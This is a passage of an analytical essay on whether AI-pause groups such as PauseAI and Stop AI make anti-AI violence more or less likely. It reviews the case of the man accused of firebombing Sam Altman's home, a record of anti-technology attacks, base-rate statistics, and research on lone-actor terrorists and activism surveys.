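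He had joined PauseAI's public server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages there, roughly three every two months. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) gives his user name as "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On 3 December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act", because "we are close to midnight". A moderator warned him that the server bans people who call for violence. PauseAI says that none of his messages called explicitly for violence and that the warning was a precaution.

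The December message looks like an announcement of the attack only in hindsight. Campaigners of every kind write such things, and when he posted it, it could as easily have been an appeal to come to a march. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action. The message contained none of these. A moderator who reported messages like it to the police would also have reported many harmless people.

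His question on Stop AI's forum about whether talking of violence would get him banned also came several months before the attack. It was a strange question from a newcomer, and the moderators might have learned more by asking why he wanted to know. But that is easy to say in hindsight, and volunteers who run an open forum can't interview everyone who makes them uneasy.

His most alarming public writing appeared on his own Substack newsletter, where he published six long posts between January and March 2026. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he compared the arrival of superior AI to the conquest of one civilisation by a more advanced one, and blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for choosing it. He then praised the Martyr, who dies for an idea, and the Warrior, who is "willing to kill too", and asked readers to follow their spirit. The newsletter had no moderator. He may have turned to it because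 the two groups' rules left him nowhere else to write such things, or because he had already made up his mind and wanted an audience.

He had also called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, according to *War Against Technology*, Lubrano's (2026) analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare and has become a hero to some extremists. Lubrano believes that this killing influenced the attack on Altman. If so, the attacker may have been motivated by fear of AI but taken the idea of targeting a chief executive from a case about health insurance.

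### Six roles or none

PauseAI says Moreno-Gama had no role, took part in no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. *The Campaign to Kill American AI Runs Through San Francisco* (2026), published on Garry Tan's site Garry's List, repeats the claim that he held six "community roles" and elsewhere calls him a PauseAI member. It does not name the roles or give a source for the number.

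If the six roles were only labels on his Discord account, he may have picked them himself, since many servers let newcomers choose labels that show where they live or what interests them. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that he "didn't get any further in onboarding or having any official role", which would fit a man who had filled in a form and done little else. But this is a guess. The names of the six labels would largely settle the question, because "moderator" or "event organiser", unlike "Texas" or "new member", would contradict PauseAI's account.

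PauseAI has an interest in playing down the connection, but its account is the better supported of the two. Its claims are specific enough that a former volunteer or a photograph from a protest could disprove them, and critics have had a strong incentive to find such a photograph.

According to PauseAI's statement, a moderator banned Moreno-Gama after news of the attack and began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone. Colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need the messages. People inclined to suspect a cover-up could cite the deletion as evidence, though PauseAI disclosed it voluntarily.

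### The prosecution

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May 2026 to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. Federal prosecutors have separately charged him with using explosives to damage property and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices under US federal law.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, says that he has a history of autism and mental illness. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into one of attempted murder to please a billionaire. In July she said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis qualifies him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyers were seeking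 diversion in June, but Ward said after the July hearing that they were not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026).

It isn't certain that he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a police search in June for an unidentified young woman who had made a phone call on his behalf two days before the attack. Maxwell mentions no link between her and a pause group. She may have had nothing to do with the attack, but that won't be clear until the police find her.

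The claim that Moreno-Gama was psychotic matters to both arguments. If it is true, perhaps no group's rules could have restrained him, and his case is weak evidence of how ordinary frightened people behave. But psychotic people often build delusions from the ideas around them, so public discussion of extinction could still have influenced his choice of target. Without it, he might have attacked somebody else or nobody at all.

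### How each side reads the two cases

Nirit Weiss-Blatt sees the two cases as connected. She told Goldman that "the warning signs were there all along", citing the lockdown at OpenAI's offices. In her view, Kirchner's case showed in November what talk of extinction could do to a committed activist, the groups kept the same message, and five months later somebody threw a firebomb. She also points to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive AI smarter than itself. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but objects to her "raising the stakes about doom".

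The resemblance between that title and Moreno-Gama's "close to midnight" proves very little, because people have used midnight as an image of catastrophe since the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947.

PauseAI treats Moreno-Gama as an example of the isolated, desperate individual its statement warns about. Elmore calls the attempt to link him to her work a smear, and says he posted on a global public server that her American group doesn't use for organising. Stop AI's defenders can say that the group noticed a change in Kirchner, one of its founders, removed him and called the police before anyone at OpenAI was harmed.

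Critics are more convincing about Kirchner, who was no outsider, since he co-founded the group, had absorbed its message and helped to write it. Yet his case is also the movement's best evidence of restraint. Defenders are right that Moreno-Gama was distant from the organisations, but his case shows that offering an outlet can have little effect. The description "isolated" is accurate, but for two years he had access to the PauseAI community, which would gladly have put him to work on petitions and protests, and he hardly used it.

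Lubrano takes a position between the two. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns about technology can feed resentment and, at the margins, lead to extreme behaviour, but that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like these. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the more careful critics, who object to what the groups tell people.

### The wider record

Most of the other violence has nothing to do with fear of extinction. The table lists the main incidents Lubrano describes from November 2025 to April 2026, plus a foiled plot from June reported by The National (2026).

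| Date | Incident | Claimed or alleged motive | Reported tie to a pause group |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France | Surveillance, border control and weapons used in Gaza | None |
| January 2026 | Attack on power cables in Berlin, which cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | The fossil fuel industry and the power used by AI data centres | None |
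| 3 April 2026 | Arrest in Rome of a 26-year-old accused of preparing acts of terrorism | A return to pre-industrial life | None |
| 6 April 2026 | Shots fired at a city councillor's home in Indianapolis | The councillor's support for a data centre, by his own account | None |
| 7 April 2026 | Incendiary attacks in Pisa, Italy, and near Bourges, France | Links between technology, research and war | None |
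| June 2026 | Foiled plot against a martial-arts event at the White House | Opposition to AI data centres, among other motives | None |

Anarchist cells claimed the attacks in Meudon, Berlin, Pisa and Bourges. They see technology as a way for the state and a rich elite to watch and control everyone else, so a treaty to pause frontier AI would not give them what they want. Anti-technology violence also predates the pause movement, whether or not the movement has added to it. The Vulkangruppe, the network behind the Berlin attack, has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, twelve years before PauseAI's first protest. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, an eco-extremist network that emerged in Latin America in 2011, has claimed 48 attacks.

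The Rome case is an example of a channel that does encourage violence. The accused man allegedly used an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers to circulate instructions for making weapons and to call for attacks on major institutions. The account's audience was larger than the tens of thousands of people who joined PauseAI's British campaign in September. If a pause group went silent, such accounts would remain and might have fewer competitors.

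The grievance in Indianapolis was local. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, found that most violent language about data centres targets the buildings, but that activists often direct vitriol at local officials too. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage expects more of this as technology executives improve their security, because councillors have little protection and make decisions that their neighbours can see. People angry about a substation or a water bill are unlikely to have been involved in PauseAI. If they become the main source of attacks, the movement will have less effect on the total number of attacks, whether it increases or reduces them.

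Some opposition comes from the far right too. Lubrano attributes part of the violence against technology to eco-fascists, who combine racial nationalism with defending nature, and notes attacks on 5G phone masts in Canada, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. The National reports a sharp rise in such plots in North America. Attacks on phone masts are a poor measure of fear of AI, but surveys of "anti-tech extremism" often include them alongside the attack on Altman.

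A campaign against Tesla in spring 2025 is a closer test of whether lawful protest replaces violence. Large peaceful demonstrations, called Tesla Takedown, opposed Elon Musk's role in the American government. During the same weeks, anarchist blogs circulated a call to burn Teslas, and people attacked dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. This shows that a wave of sabotage can occur alongside a busy peaceful movement, even when angry people have a lawful outlet. It doesn't refute the argument that such outlets reduce violence, because there might have been more fires without the demonstrations, and the arsonists had aims of their own.

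The Zizians are the hardest group to classify. They were a small circle around a blogger known as Ziz, and came from the Californian community of self-described rationalists where much of the early worry about AI developed. The authorities have linked them to six deaths between 2022 and early 2025. The victims in January 2025 included a landlord who was due to testify against members of the group and a Border Patrol agent who died in a shoot-out after a traffic stop. The group cared about AI risk, veganism and an unusual theory of the mind. Its members had quarrelled with AI safety organisations, and some protested outside a rationalist event in 2019, but the killings were not attacks on AI companies. The circle also formed years before PauseAI existed. The case is relevant only to a broad form of the alarm argument, that a community preoccupied with the end of the world can produce a dangerous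 offshoot.

A full list would also include a second incident at Altman's home, threats at Anthropic, and the ransacking of a laboratory in September 2026. None of these can count for or against the movement without evidence of who was responsible, why they acted, and whether they had any contact with a pause group.

### A record without a database

Nobody has a reliable count of these attacks. Lubrano says that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism, and that existing databases list many of the incidents as left-wing, anarchist, radical environmentalist or right-wing. An arson attack on a data centre may therefore be recorded as anarchist. He wants researchers to recode the old records by motive.

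The gap matters to the argument about the movement because one cannot say that violence has risen since PauseAI began in 2023 without knowing how much there was before. Some of the apparent rise may also come from a change in labelling, since journalists and police probably now look for an AI motive that they would have overlooked a few years ago. For example, reports in 2019 might have described sabotage of a power line near a data centre as an attack on the grid, whereas the same act could count as anti-AI violence in 2026.

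Counts also depend on their purpose. A broad list of attacks on technology since 2011 includes about 60 from the Vulkangruppe and the Latin American network alone. A list limited to people who feared extinction from AI, had contact with a pause group, and allegedly carried out an attack on the industry contains only Moreno-Gama. Including threats would add Kirchner. Critics such as Garry's List mix the two lists when they cite the Indianapolis shooting alongside the attack on Altman.

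*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), published in October by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. The comparison is sensible because the anti-AI record is short, while enough time has passed to see whether the first attacks for older causes led to more. But the paper addresses a different question from whether PauseAI makes violence more or less likely. Fear of AI could become a lasting source of terrorism with or without a peaceful movement, and a movement could greatly affect the risk of violence even if that never happens.

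### What so few cases can show

These cases are far too few to show whether the movement raises or lowers the number of attacks, which is the main disagreement in this debate. They can disprove absolute claims, though few people in the debate make them. If the allegations are true, Kirchner's case shows that years of disciplined non-violent activism don't guarantee that a person won't become dangerous, and Moreno-Gama's shows that a warning from a moderator isn't always enough. Stop AI's calls to the police show that activists don't always protect their own.

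Suppose that two attacks a year are normal. The actual number will vary by luck, and if the attacks are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each total. The chance of exactly k attacks when λ are expected is:

**P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!**

With λ = 2, the chances of none, one, two and three attacks in a year are 13.5, 27.1, 27.1 and 18.0 percent. These add up to about 86 percent, which leaves a 14 percent chance of four or more. So about one year in seven would have at least double the average number of attacks even if the underlying rate stayed the same. The next table compares this with the case where the underlying rate has doubled.

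| Attacks in one year | Chance if two are expected | Chance if four are expected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% |

Researchers commonly treat a result as notable if chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. By that standard, it would take six attacks in a year to show that the rate had risen. Even if the movement had doubled the rate, there would be a 79 percent chance of seeing five or fewer attacks, too few to detect the increase.

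The defenders' claim that the movement reduces violence is even harder to confirm. If PauseAI had halved the rate from two attacks a year to one, there would be a 37 percent chance of a year with no attacks. But there would be a 13.5 percent chance of such a year even if the rate were still two, so one year's figures could not confirm the reduction at the usual 5 percent significance level, even if no attacks occurred.

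More years of data would help, but slowly. Five years would give about an 84 percent chance of detecting a doubling from two attacks a year to four, if everyone agreed beforehand on the normal rate. Smaller effects would take too long to detect. In one of the invented examples in the model above, the movement increased attacks by 14 percent. Detecting that change with 80 percent reliability would take about 170 years.

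Moreno-Gama's presence on PauseAI's server is also evidence about whether joining raises or lowers the risk of violence, and its strength can be estimated. Suppose again that 30 percent of the people most frightened of AI had joined the server. If joining had no effect, there would be a 30 percent chance that any given attacker was a member. If joining doubled a person's risk of attacking, the chance would be 46 percent, and if it halved the risk, 18 percent. An attacker is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be a member if joining doubles the risk as if it halves it. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely would now put the odds at 72 to 28 in favour of doubling.

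That supports the critics, but only slightly. Its strength cannot exceed 4 to 1 for effects of this size, however few frightened people use the server. It is weaker if people already close to violence are especially likely to seek out others who share their fear. If 60 percent of them would have joined anyway, the ratio falls to about 1.75 to 1. It also depends on Moreno-Gama being the attacker, which a court has to decide. And it concerns only the server, although his fear came largely from videos and public figures.

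All these calculations assume that attacks happen independently, which may not be true. Four of the events in this record, in Rome, Indianapolis, Pisa and San Francisco, happened within eight days in April 2026. Lubrano sees no coordinated campaign behind them, but he thinks the attack on Altman could inspire imitators. If one attack makes another more likely, attacks will come in clusters, and a year with many attacks will be even weaker evidence of a lasting change.

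## Studies of people who attacked alone

Few attacks have involved fear of AI, but researchers have compared the lives of hundreds of people who attacked alone for other causes. Most were jihadists, white supremacists or opponents of abortion, so they are an imperfect guide to someone frightened by a technology. Their cases still give some idea of how often lone attackers had contact with a movement, and how often somebody knew an attack was coming.

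### How researchers reconstruct a life

Researchers who try to interview lone attackers rarely succeed. In *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, Hamm and Spaaij (2015) counted about 20 lone attackers in American prisons, and an ethics board ruled out roughly half because of severe mental illness. Getting permission to study seven others took more than a year. One of the seven never answered, two refused for fear of harming their appeals, and two exchanged 20 letters with the researchers before declining to take part. Another backed out of an interview when prison staff asked him to sign a form releasing his words to the news media. The seventh talked for six hours.

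Researchers work mostly from court documents, newspaper archives, biographies and the attackers' own writings. They draw up a codebook, a fixed list of questions such as whether the attacker lived alone or had lost a job, and answer each question for each attacker. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert did this in *Bombing Alone* (2014) for 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned an attack. Three coders answered every question separately and then reconciled their answers. Most of the material came from searches of a news database, according to Welner's review, also titled *Bombing Alone*.

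Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, looked more closely at fewer people. They took 43 well-documented cases from Gill's list, added 12, and coded 198 variables for each. For five Dutch attackers they also obtained police files and interviewed investigators and prosecutors. Since most of the 55 cases also appear in *Bombing Alone*, agreement between the two studies isn't independent confirmation. The sample also favours well-documented attackers, who may have been unusually talkative.

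Relying on newspapers causes a further problem, because a reporter who doesn't mention an attacker's friends may never have looked for any. It helps that Schuurman and colleagues report how often they couldn't find an answer. They identified an event that set off the planning in 44 percent of cases but had no information in another 22 percent, so the true share could be anywhere from 44 to 66 percent.

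### Contact with a movement

Hamm and Spaaij studied 98 American cases from 1940 to 2013. They set aside 15 police sting operations, in which the suspect dealt with informants or undercover agents. That left 38 attackers from before 11 September 2001 and 45 from after.

| Finding | Gill, Horgan and Deckert | Schuurman and colleagues | Hamm and Spaaij (before / after September 2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
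| Attackers | 119 | 55 | 38 / 45 |
| Ties to a wider movement | 48% met activists in person, 35% online | 62% knew radicals or extremists | 63% / 42% sympathised with an extremist group |
| Membership | About a third had recently joined a group or movement | 31% had belonged to a radical group at some point | Current members of terrorist groups excluded |
| Recent crisis | About a third were under unusual stress | 44% had a clear triggering event | 84% / 71% had a triggering event |
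| Others knew the person's beliefs | 79% | 86% | – |
| Others knew of a plan or intention | 58% knew something of the preparations | 26% revealed a specific intention | 84% / 76% signalled an intention |

The studies define their terms differently, so figures in the same row aren't strictly comparable. But none of the studies fits the popular picture of a lone attacker as a hermit who works out his cause by himself.

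Lone attackers do seem to get many of their ideas from other people, which supports one step of the alarm argument. In *Bombing Alone*, 68 percent had read a movement's literature or propaganda. In Schuurman and colleagues' sample, 78 percent had come across people or material that encouraged or justified violence. But many attackers in this second sample moved among people who tolerated or praised killing, which limits the comparison with PauseAI. Schuurman and colleagues think such contacts matter because people overcome their reluctance to kill more easily when others call violence effective and acceptable. PauseAI members hear the opposite, so if this explanation is right, contact with PauseAI should strengthen that reluctance.

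A movement can still supply a motive without approving of violence. Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, drew inspiration for his manifesto from a wider anti-Islamic movement that mostly opposes lethal violence. His case is closer to what Nirit Weiss-Blatt fears. Hamm and Spaaij also looked for "enablers", people who unwittingly help an attacker or inspire him. They found one in 57 percent of the earlier cases and 67 percent of the later ones, and nearly all of these enablers only inspired the attacker. The most common enablers range from Osama bin Laden, who called openly for killing, to the broadcaster Alex Jones, who is known for conspiracy theories. So someone can count as an enabler without telling anybody to attack. But the label doesn't establish that the attacker would have stayed peaceful without the enabler's influence.

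Welner, a forensic psychiatrist, points out that if a third of the attackers in *Bombing Alone* had recently joined a movement, two-thirds had not. He suspects that many lone attackers want to destroy something and adopt a cause that lets them feel righteous about it. If he is right, a movement would influence whom these people attack more than whether they attack.

### Isolation, illness and crisis

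The evidence partly supports PauseAI's picture of the desperate individual acting alone. Gill and his co-authors describe 53 percent of the attackers they studied as socially isolated, and 37 percent lived alone. The isolation often followed a recent conflict with other people, so some of these men had become isolated shortly before they attacked.

*Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 45 lone attackers with 58 people who took part in terrorist violence as members of a group. The lone attackers were more isolated, seemed to have weaker social skills, and had little experience of non-violent activism. The last finding helps to explain why some terrorists act alone, but it is little evidence for the outlet argument, which holds that activism makes a person less likely to become a terrorist. The people in the comparison group were also terrorists, and they had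 done more campaigning. Lawful activism may have introduced them to accomplices whom the lone attackers never met.

Mental illness is much more common among lone attackers than among group members. In *Bombing Alone*, 31 percent of lone attackers had a history of mental health problems. *A false dichotomy* (Corner and Gill, 2015), which also used a dataset of 119 lone attackers, calculated that their odds of having a mental illness were 13.49 times those of group members. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it, so if 31 percent of lone attackers were ill, about 3 percent of group members were. One likely reason is that terrorist groups turn away recruits who seem unreliable. A study led by Jonathan Kenyon used a wider definition, which included neurodivergence and personality disorders, and found such conditions in 57 percent of lone attackers, 45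 percent of those who attacked in pairs and 10 percent of those in groups.

People who are ill can still plan, and at least 71 percent of the attackers Schuurman and colleagues studied made some kind of plan. If Daniel Moreno-Gama was as ill as his lawyer says, he would be a fairly typical lone attacker.

Recent personal crises are common but far from universal. About a third of the people in *Bombing Alone* were under unusual stress, and for about a quarter of the whole sample that stress had risen within the past year. Forty percent were unemployed, but only about one in nine of all the attackers had lost a job in the previous six months. Hamm and Spaaij found a mixture of personal and political grievances in about 80 percent of cases. In a later book covering more than 200 incidents, *The Age of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Hamm and Spaaij, 2017), they argue that this mixture leads people to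 befriend sympathisers online. A movement offers such a person a response to his political grievance. Petitioning won't solve personal problems such as a troubled marriage or a lost job, though the company at meetings might help him.

### What other people knew

Researchers call it "leakage" when attackers reveal their beliefs or plans beforehand, deliberately or not. The 55 attackers studied by Schuurman and colleagues revealed their beliefs more often than specific plans. Of these attackers, 86 percent told others about their extreme convictions, and 58 percent led someone to think they were doing something suspicious and perhaps violent. A third spoke of wanting to commit some kind of attack, and 26 percent revealed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person. The leakage usually began years before the attack.

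Attackers with a single cause are the closest match to someone who might attack out of fear of AI. *Bombing Alone* found that they were more likely than other attackers to give a specific warning, but that fewer people knew about their planning. Welner cautions that this group was small and combined opponents of abortion with environmentalists and animal-rights activists.

Kenyon's study also found that lone attackers were more likely than others to signal their intentions online. Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* reports that 30 percent of lone attackers completed their plan, compared with about 40 percent of pairs and groups. It also reports that police and security services stopped most plots of every kind.

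Warning signs can help prevent an attack only if someone reports them in time. PoliceOne describes 20 attackers in the United States, 18 of whom had shown signs that bystanders noticed. Family and close friends were best placed to see the signs but often reluctant to tell the police. Company employees and community leaders saw less but were more willing to report it. Even a prompt report can come too late. In November 2013 Paul Ciancia sent his brother text messages suggesting that he was about to kill himself, and his father called the police. Officers reached his flat in Los Angeles six minutes after the call reached them, but he had begun shooting people at the airport 45 minutes earlier.

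Organisers of a protest movement fall somewhere between the relatives and the employers. They may read what a person writes every week, and they have less reason than his parents to protect him and a strong reason to prevent an attack, which would disgrace their cause. Stop AI's calls to the police about Sam Kirchner are consistent with this. But organisers can't notice a change in someone who has stopped talking to them.

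### At the edge of the movement

Lasse Lindekilde, Stefan Malthaner and Francis O'Connor (2019) traced the relationships of 30 lone attackers over time to try to explain why such attackers end up alone if most of them know other radicals. They distinguish people embedded in a radical milieu, a circle of activists and sympathisers, from people who stayed at its edge.

About half of these attackers had close ties to a radical group or network at some point. Some were still active in one when they attacked. They acted alone because they thought their comrades were unwilling or unable to take part, or because they wanted to protect them from the consequences. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995, was well connected among American militias. Others had left their group or been expelled, or the group had fallen apart. One Danish man joined a militia in Somalia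 but had to leave it after an arrest in Kenya. He went home, withdrew from his friends in frustration and decided to attack alone.

The other half stayed on the fringes. Some were too passive or indecisive to become real members even when they had the chance. Some pushed themselves forward but had such poor social skills that the others kept them at a distance. A few swung between commitment and withdrawal, and other militants didn't trust them. In Aarhus University's *Lone Terrorists Not That Lonely*, which describes a larger project covering 140 cases, Lindekilde calls this "peripheral drifter" pathway one of the most typical. He told ScienceNordic that such on-and-off contact is hard to spot unless many authorities pool what they know.

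Moreno-Gama posted occasionally over two years, which resembles the passive pattern. Kirchner's history is closer to that of an embedded member who fell out with his group.

Both halves of the sample raise problems for PauseAI's defenders. The embedded attackers had friends and a role but still attacked, though their friends often favoured violence. The cases of those at the edge suggest that the people who most need company may be the worst at finding it, which is a reason to think that m in the model above, the share of dangerous people whom the movement reaches, is small. Yet even loose contact with a movement can pass on its worldview.

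According to Hamm and Spaaij, American lone attackers before 2001 had most often become radical in an extremist group that they later abandoned. Someone whom a group has thrown out may be angrier and lonelier, which is a problem for any group that relies on expulsion. But organisers tend to reject people who already worry them, so later violence by some of those people wouldn't prove that the rejection had made them more dangerous.

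### The people who never attacked

All the percentages so far have the same weakness because the researchers began with attackers. The finding that 62 percent of lone attackers knew other radicals means little without the matching figure for equally angry people who never attacked anyone. If that figure were also 62 percent, contact would have made no visible difference. If it were 80 percent, attackers would have had less contact than their peaceful counterparts, and contact might even have made people less likely to attack. O'Connor, Lindekilde and Malthaner write in *Radicalisation of ‘lone actors’* that many people hold views that endorse violence, and only a minute fraction of them ever carry out an attack.

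The same problem affects findings about the order of events. Schuurman and colleagues found that attackers tended to join non-radical circles first and radical ones later, then make extreme statements, and then prepare their attacks. Because the sample contains only attackers, it leaves out people who joined a lawful group and stayed there, or lost interest and left. Critics of the pause movement therefore can't use this sequence alone to show that lawful politics leads to violence.

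*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared lone attackers with 2,108 members of the public, who were asked the same questions. The attackers were more likely to have a criminal record, a diagnosed mental disorder, a history of substance abuse or no job, and less likely to have children. Having a comparison group is an improvement, but the general public is the wrong one for this question, because most people aren't terrified of anything in particular. The dataset Schuurman and Carthy used comes closer. It matches 103 people involved in terrorist violence with 103 who held extremist views but never used such violence. However, all of them were jihadists or right-wing extremists, and because the researchers chose equal numbers of violent and nonviolent people, the dataset can't be used to estimate how rarely an extremist becomes violent.

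In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) applied a checklist of 18 warning signs to the man who committed the deadliest attack on Jews in American history. They found 13 of the signs (72 percent), including a sense that violence was the last resort. They also traced his influence on later attackers. Imitation seems to be common, since Hamm and Spaaij saw signs of it in a third of their cases. But Amman and colleagues already knew about the attack when they looked for the warning signs, which makes their findings harder to interpret. We also can't tell from a single case how many bitter men who never hurt anyone would have scored 13.

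### Why membership predicts so little

Most attackers could belong to a pause movement even if almost none of its members attacked anyone. Suppose that a million people are very worried about AI, that 50,000 of them belong to a pause group, and that ten of the million attack somebody in a year. Suppose six of those ten are members, which is close to the share of lone attackers who knew radicals. Members would then be 28 times as likely to attack as other worried people. Yet 49,994 of the 50,000 members would have attacked nobody, so a prediction that a particular member would attack would almost always be wrong.

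The large difference between members and non-members also wouldn't prove that membership did any harm. Suppose that 20,000 of the million people are in severe distress and that all ten attackers are among them. Suppose also that 12,000 of the distressed people join in search of company, and that joining has no effect on what they do.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried people | 50,000 | 950,000 |
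| Of these, in severe distress | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Attackers in a year | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of attacking, all | 1 in 8,333 | 1 in 237,500 |
| Chance of attacking, severely distressed | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A severely distressed person is as likely to attack inside the movement as outside it. Members have a higher rate of attacks only because 24 percent of them are in severe distress, compared with less than 1 percent of non-members. Membership could even lower the risk without anyone noticing. If joining cut the risk by a third, there would be four attackers among the members instead of six, and members would still be 19 times as likely to attack as non-members.

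A person's remarks are a better guide to whether they will attack than the groups they join. Suppose that eight of the ten attackers hint at violence beforehand, and that one in 1,000 of the other worried people says something similar. Eight attackers and about 1,000 others would then have made such remarks, so one in 126 of these people would go on to attack. If three of the ten attackers name a specific target, and only one in 50,000 of the others does, about one in eight of the people who name a target would attack, but the other seven attackers would not have named one.

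The police couldn't reasonably arrest a thousand people to stop eight. But a private conversation is a much smaller step than an arrest. In this example, only about 55 of the people who hinted at violence belong to the movement, few enough for organisers to talk to each of them if they are still in touch.

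## Experiments and surveys on failed protest, fear and support for violence

Unlike biographies of attackers, surveys and experiments include the many people who care as much about a cause as attackers do but never hurt anyone. However, they record what people say they would do, and almost none of the respondents will ever be violent.

### Are activists readier for violence?

*Measuring Political Mobilization* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2009) introduced two short questionnaires for comparing peaceful and violent intentions. Respondents name the group or cause they care about most. Four statements then measure activism, defined as willingness to take legal, non-violent action. They cover joining an organisation that fights for the group's rights, giving it money, volunteering for it, and travelling for an hour to a rally. Another four measure radicalism, defined as willingness to take illegal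 or violent action. They cover continuing to support an organisation that sometimes breaks the law or uses violence, joining a protest that might turn violent, and attacking police who are beating members of the group.

The radicalism measured by this scale is milder than the violence people fear from a lone attacker. Someone who supports Stop AI's sit-ins could agree with the statement about breaking the law and still oppose all violence. None of the statements describes a planned attack on someone who hasn't used force.

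American officials and journalists had described radicalisation as a conveyor belt carrying people from grievance, through activism, to terrorism. Moskalenko and McCauley tested this idea on 140 American students, 146 Ukrainian students and a representative panel of 429 American adults, of whom 349 named a suitable group. The table counts people as having activist or radical intentions if their average answer was clearly on the agreeing side. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

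| Sample | Correlation between activism and radicalism | Radical intentions among people with activist intentions | Radical intentions among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students | 0.42 | 17% | 2% |
| Ukrainian students, on behalf of their country | 0.37 | 11% | 7% |
| Ukrainian students, on behalf of a political party | 0.57 | 33% | 2% |
| American adults | 0.39 | 16% | 4% |

A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the scores have in common, so at 0.39 the two scales share about 15 percent of their variation.

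Moskalenko and McCauley emphasise that most would-be activists have no radical intentions, and conclude that the conveyor belt is a misleading metaphor. The last column is less favourable to the pause movement, because it shows that American adults with activist intentions were about four times as likely as other adults to have radical ones. Activism may not be the reason, though. People who care intensely about a cause will tend to score higher on both scales, while many of those in the last column may not care enough to do anything. A fair test of the outlet argument would compare activists with inactive people who care just as much.

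The adults also reported their past political action. Of the 209 who had taken some legal action, 26 had also taken illegal action, and nobody had taken illegal action alone. This is weak evidence that radicals start out as activists, because the survey didn't ask which kind of action came first, and nearly half of the sample had been activists by a generous standard that included attending a talk. In Ukraine, most students with radical intentions for their country had no activist intentions, so people can also become radical in other ways.

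Ukrainian students who scored higher on radicalism for their country also tended to score higher on radicalism for their party, with a correlation of 0.81. For activism, the correlation was only 0.47. A few people may be ready to use force for whatever cause they adopt, as Welner suspects of lone attackers. Moskalenko and McCauley offer another explanation, that people who have broken the law for one cause find it easier to do so for another. If they are right, Stop AI's willingness to break the law would be more worrying.

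Later work suggests that very committed activists are a different group from radicals. Pavlović, Moskalenko and McCauley (2022), in *Two classes of political activists*, sorted 530 American students and 670 prisoners by their patterns of answers and found that strong activists and radicals formed separate groups. Radicals made up 12 percent of the students and 20 percent of the prisoners. Radical prisoners were also more likely than other prisoners to belong to a gang, which again suggests a readiness to use force that doesn't depend on one political cause.

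Bartlett, Birdwell and King came closer to the fair test by comparing 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims who had radical views but had never used violence. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) reports that both groups distrusted their governments and hated Western foreign policy, but the non-violent radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest, as the outlet argument predicts. But the non-violent radicals were also more likely to have a job and a university education, and either might explain both why they protested and why they stayed peaceful. With only 28 people in one group, the study could not have separated these influences reliably.

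### Why opinions are a poor guide to acts

Even a large rise in support for violence might produce few extra attacks. McCauley and Moskalenko explain this with two pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. The opinion pyramid runs from people who don't care about the cause, through sympathisers and people who think violence is justified, to those who feel personally obliged to use it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and somebody high in one may be at the bottom of the other.

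Polls found that at least 5 percent of British Muslims, or about 50,000 adults, thought suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes justified. Perhaps hundreds took any part in jihadist violence. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Some people join in violence without holding radical ideas, because a friend asks them to or they want status or revenge.

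If the same is true of fear of AI, a speech that persuades a thousand more people that violence is justified might lead to fewer than ten violent acts, and possibly none. Even one would be a harm. But opinion polls can't measure the size of that harm, because people persuaded by a speech may be much less likely to act than those who already held the opinion.

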